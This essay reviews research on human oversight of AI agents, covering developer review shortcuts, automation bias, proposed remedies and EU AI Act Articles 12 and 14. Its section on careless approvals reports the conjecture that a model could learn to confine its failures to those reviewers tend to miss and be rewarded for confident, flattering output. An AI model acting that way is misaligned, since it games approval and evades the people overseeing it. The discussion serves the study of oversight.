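The developers rarely watched agents work. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted, and they noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that corrections seldom got an agent back on track, so they stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that watching was unnecessary because the developers gave agents small tasks. This is plausible, since most turns in the SWE-chat logs were also short. It fits less well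 with Anthropic's view that experienced users move from approving actions to watching them.

Most of the discussion was about reviewing code after agents had written it. One developer read every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on their knowledge of it. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was slow because the developers hadn't written the code. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. The developers also felt they had to review everything again after each fix, in case the agent had changed something else.

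### Shortcuts in reviewing

To save time, developers relied on four assumptions:

- **The agent did what its plan described.** One developer looked at the plan and the result and ignored everything in between. But in *Plan-Then-Execute*, the agent often chose the wrong itinerary for Japan while following a correct plan.
- **Code that passes its tests is correct.** One developer argued that people could stop reading code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests.
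- **A quick look will reveal problems.** Another skimmed the agent's explanations to see whether its changes matched them.
- **It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects.** A third released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line, and the lines "looked legit".

Testing is the best of these, because software runs the tests and nobody has to rely on the model's report of the result. But a test covers only what someone thought to check. A test that required ten universities with one price each would pass the faulty tuition table. Comparing an agent's changes with its explanations is weaker, because the same model wrote both. One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although both agents can make the same mistake.

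Dhanorkar and colleagues first disagreed about whether these practices were risky shortcuts or ways of coping, then decided they were imperfect but necessary. The interviews can't show how risky the practices were, because nobody counted the errors that got through.

### Bainbridge's irony and automation bias

These developers could draw on years of writing code themselves. "Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) suggests that such experience may not last. As automation improves, failures become rarer, so operators get less practice at handling them. The failures that remain tend to be the unusual ones that need the most skill.

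An operator's skill fades over months or years, but situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding the relevant state of things, can disappear within an hour. In the tuition example, it would include knowing that the extraction step took resident prices and that two emails have already gone out. An expert just back from lunch may lack this awareness, while a beginner who has watched every step may have most of it and still not know what to do.

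People may also misjudge the work they review. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. Unlike approval fatigue, it can affect a well-rested person reading the first request of the day. It may be one reason Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Anchoring is a related bias in which people's judgement shifts towards the first suggestion they see. The science journalists worried about this when they considered AI-written headlines.

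### How careless approvals could shape later models

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems feed one another, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument runs as follows:

1. People who hand work to agents have fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare viewpoints and build up knowledge.
2. Their skills weaken, and beginners may never acquire the skills at all.
3. They fall back on shortcuts and approve more of what they see.
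4. Developers treat the approvals as signs of success and use them to train or evaluate the system.
5. Later versions produce whatever wins quick approval, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
6. People check these even less carefully, and the cycle continues.

This can happen without any developer intending it whenever approval stops being a good measure of correct work, much as Hedwig could learn from approvals that people gave without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues add that a model might learn which failures people tend to notice and limit its own to those they tend to miss.

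They rightly call the feedback loop "potential". They cite evidence for some of the links, such as research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them, but they don't report a case in which careless approvals made an agent harder to supervise.

Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are shifting towards training models on feedback from other models, and see this as a reason to doubt that human feedback will correct the problem. But the shift would also give careless human approvals less influence. Training could still reward models for sounding confident, because the models that judged customer-service transcripts in Advani's study also tended to accept a confident closing message as true.

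### What the research on skill loss measured

The claim that supervision damages skill rests mostly on research into other kinds of AI use.

| Research that Mitchell and colleagues cite | What it examined | Why it is only indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Doctors' skill at colonoscopy after exposure to AI, in an observational study at several centres | Other changes over the same period could have affected the doctors |
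| Kosmyna and colleagues | Brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model | Connectivity doesn't measure how well someone finds errors |
| Zhai and colleagues | Students who relied too much on AI dialogue systems, in a review of earlier studies | The students were learning a subject, not supervising an agent |

The colonoscopy study is the most relevant because it concerns experts and a skill they need when the AI is absent. Mitchell and colleagues don't give the size of any of these effects, so their paper doesn't show how quickly a supervisor might lose skill or how much that would matter.

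Some of their other evidence is anecdotal. They write that users gradually hand over the demanding tasks they must do themselves to understand a situation, and cite a Substack post by a doctor who had stopped using AI scribes. Two descriptions of how dull it is to supervise AI come from a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post. These accounts may be accurate, but people who are happy with their agents have less reason to write about them.

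Using AI is also different from supervising it. Someone who lets a model write an essay may do very little thinking, while a developer who reads every line of an agent's code still gets plenty of practice at reading code, though less at writing it. It is still unknown whether reading alone maintains the skill needed to find mistakes, and the interviews don't settle the question. The developer who struggled to change a font size did so because the code was unfamiliar, not because they had forgotten how to program, and a colleague's code might have caused the same trouble.

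To test directly whether supervising agents erodes skill, researchers could take people of similar skill and have half do a job themselves for several months while the others supervise agents doing it, then have both groups look for errors in the same work. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to expect some loss of skill, especially among people who approve work without reading it, but the general claim that oversight itself causes the loss is a conjecture.

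### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues collect a long list of remedies, most of them from earlier research on automation. Six cover most of the ground:

| Remedy | How it works | What the cited support is about |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own view first | The person writes down an answer before seeing the agent's | Decisions made with advice from an AI system |
| Batch review | The agent finishes a logical unit of work, then shows all the changes together | Supervision of AI agents |
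| Planted errors | Someone inserts known mistakes to see whether the reviewer catches them | X-ray screening of airport baggage |
| Rotation | People move between tasks, or between work with and without AI | Monitoring of automated systems, including unmanned vehicles |
| Unaided practice | Experts regularly do the task without AI | Harm to workers' skills, and a medical journal's editorial |
| Separation of roles | The reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the work | An analysis of what effective oversight requires |

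Mitchell and colleagues describe no trial in which any of these ideas improved the supervision of an AI agent. The ideas may still be good, but results from baggage screening may not apply to someone reading a 40-page report.

Recording one's own view before seeing the agent's result has some of the most relevant evidence behind it. Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept an AI system's advice, can reduce overreliance. Mitchell and colleagues cite the same work as early evidence that people may dislike such systems. The method suits a few large decisions, since nobody could do this for every shell command. Before the tuition run, for example, a user could write down what counts as tuition and which universities they expect to be cheapest, and might then question a state university at the bottom of the ranking.

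The study by Zhou and colleagues is probably the best test of grouped review. Intermediate checks saved time compared with a single check at the end, which suggests that batch size matters. A large batch interrupts people less often but gives them more unfamiliar work to read at once, which is why the developers in the interviews preferred small pieces.

Planted errors measure reviewers' attention more than they improve it, and organizations would need many of them to measure it reliably. If misses were independent, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors would still miss at least one of ten planted errors 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so sending everyone who missed one for retraining would punish many careful people. If the planted errors are all obvious, such as a command that deletes a database, a good score wouldn't show that the reviewer can notice subtler errors, such as a missing price.

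Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting problems for the agent too. For example, someone could delete a file and then ask the agent to summarize it, to see whether it reports that the file is missing. They also propose watching for reviewers who spend less and less time on each request while approving at least as many, or who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know the system times them may also leave a request open for a minute without reading it.

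Rotating supervisors to other tasks can restore their attention, but it won't teach them anything about the work they supervise. Doing that work unaided should help preserve their skill, but it takes back some of the time the agent saved, which gives employers a reason to drop practice sessions when deadlines are close.

Separating the roles of user and reviewer removes the temptation to approve work in order to finish sooner. It also means the reviewer knows less about the task. In the tuition example, an independent reviewer wouldn't know where the student lives unless somebody told them. A person working alone can't separate the roles because they are the only available reviewer.

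### Whether the problem will solve itself

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections to their position, including that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorize, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up.

People clearly do adapt to working with agents. The developers had changed how they divided tasks, planned and tested. But how people adapt depends on the feedback they get. A developer whose program crashes learns to check that part next time, while a user who never finds out that two prices were wrong learns to trust the agent. So adaptation will probably help people catch errors that show up quickly, but make them worse at catching errors that stay hidden.

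Another objection is that better tools will be enough. They may solve most of the problem where a machine can verify the answer, but they can't verify a preference that nobody has expressed. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection, but argue that explanations still depend on a person's attention and judgement, and that no interface can fix an exhausting schedule or put the right expert in the job. The modest benefit of explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment supports them. Their argument is less convincing for tools that do the checking themselves. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than its testers did, and software can confirm a refund in a database without relying on a person's attention.

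The third objection is that alignment, meaning training AI systems to act as people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that safety frameworks and laws require oversight now, and that different users want conflicting things. The legal argument is the weakest, since lawmakers can change a requirement that no longer serves a purpose. The argument about users is much stronger, because even a perfectly aligned agent would need someone to decide which students the tuition table was for.

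### Articles 12 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this supervision, but only for high-risk systems. These include systems for certain uses in areas such as education, employment, essential services and law enforcement, as well as safety components of some regulated products. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. An agent that filters job applicants would probably be high-risk, while one that compares tuition for a prospective student probably wouldn't. Many cases are unclear, and in one study they cite, experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

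The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it reaches the market, and monitor its operation, according to the text in RGPD's *Article 12*.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient because they miss failures in how people delegate, supervise and repair the work. It proposes keeping a minimum record of the interaction as well. This would be useful, although a log can show that someone clicked "approve" after four seconds without showing what they understood.

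Article 14 is about human oversight. Its central requirement is that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that the people assigned to oversee it can do the five things in this table, which come from the European Commission's *Article 14*:

| What the overseer must be able to do | The difficulty with agents |
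|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Agents can act faster than people can read |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it |
| Interpret the output correctly | The model's account may leave out what influenced the result |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A person can reject a recommendation but can't unsend an email |
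| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The person has to notice the problem in time |

For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

None of these duties applies yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), cites delays in the technical standards that companies need to comply. It also softens a duty that affects overseers. Organizations must still take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff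 understand it well enough.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes control that is hard to establish over agents, because people would have to understand an agent's behaviour as it happens and be able to halt or reverse it. They also find that although providers must design oversight measures, the Act doesn't clearly require the deployer, the organization using the system, to put complex measures into practice. The deployer must assign competent people with the training and authority to do the job, but an employer could appoint a well-trained recruiter to oversee a hiring agent and then give them 500 decisions to review in a day.

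Whether a person can meet these duties depends on how strictly regulators read them. Article 14 requires measures that suit the risk, and the overseer must be "enabled" to act "as appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't require anyone to follow every action of a large group of agents, which no one could do. A recruiter who sees the criteria for each rejection, can open the original application and has time to overturn the decision could plausibly meet these duties.

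Under a lenient reading, a system could comply by having a stop button, a warning about automation bias and a trained overseer, even if the overseer still misses most of the errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is "effective" or when overseers recognize their own automation bias. Planting errors could provide a partial test, since it measures what people catch rather than what the interface lets them do.

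Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that people should do more of their oversight before the agent starts. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving every reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, while a monthly summary could reveal a breach of confidentiality only after it had happened. They propose that the research leader set out rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance, inspect the results afterwards and revise the rules. For example, the agent might draft routine replies on its own but have to ask before mentioning unpublished work.

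Baum and colleagues consider this method arguably compatible with Article 14 and present it as a supplement to live intervention. The more careful developers in the interviews already did something similar with their standing instructions. The method demands more foresight but less sustained attention, which people are bad at. If the first set of rules leaves something out, the method depends on the user finding the mistake when they inspect the results.
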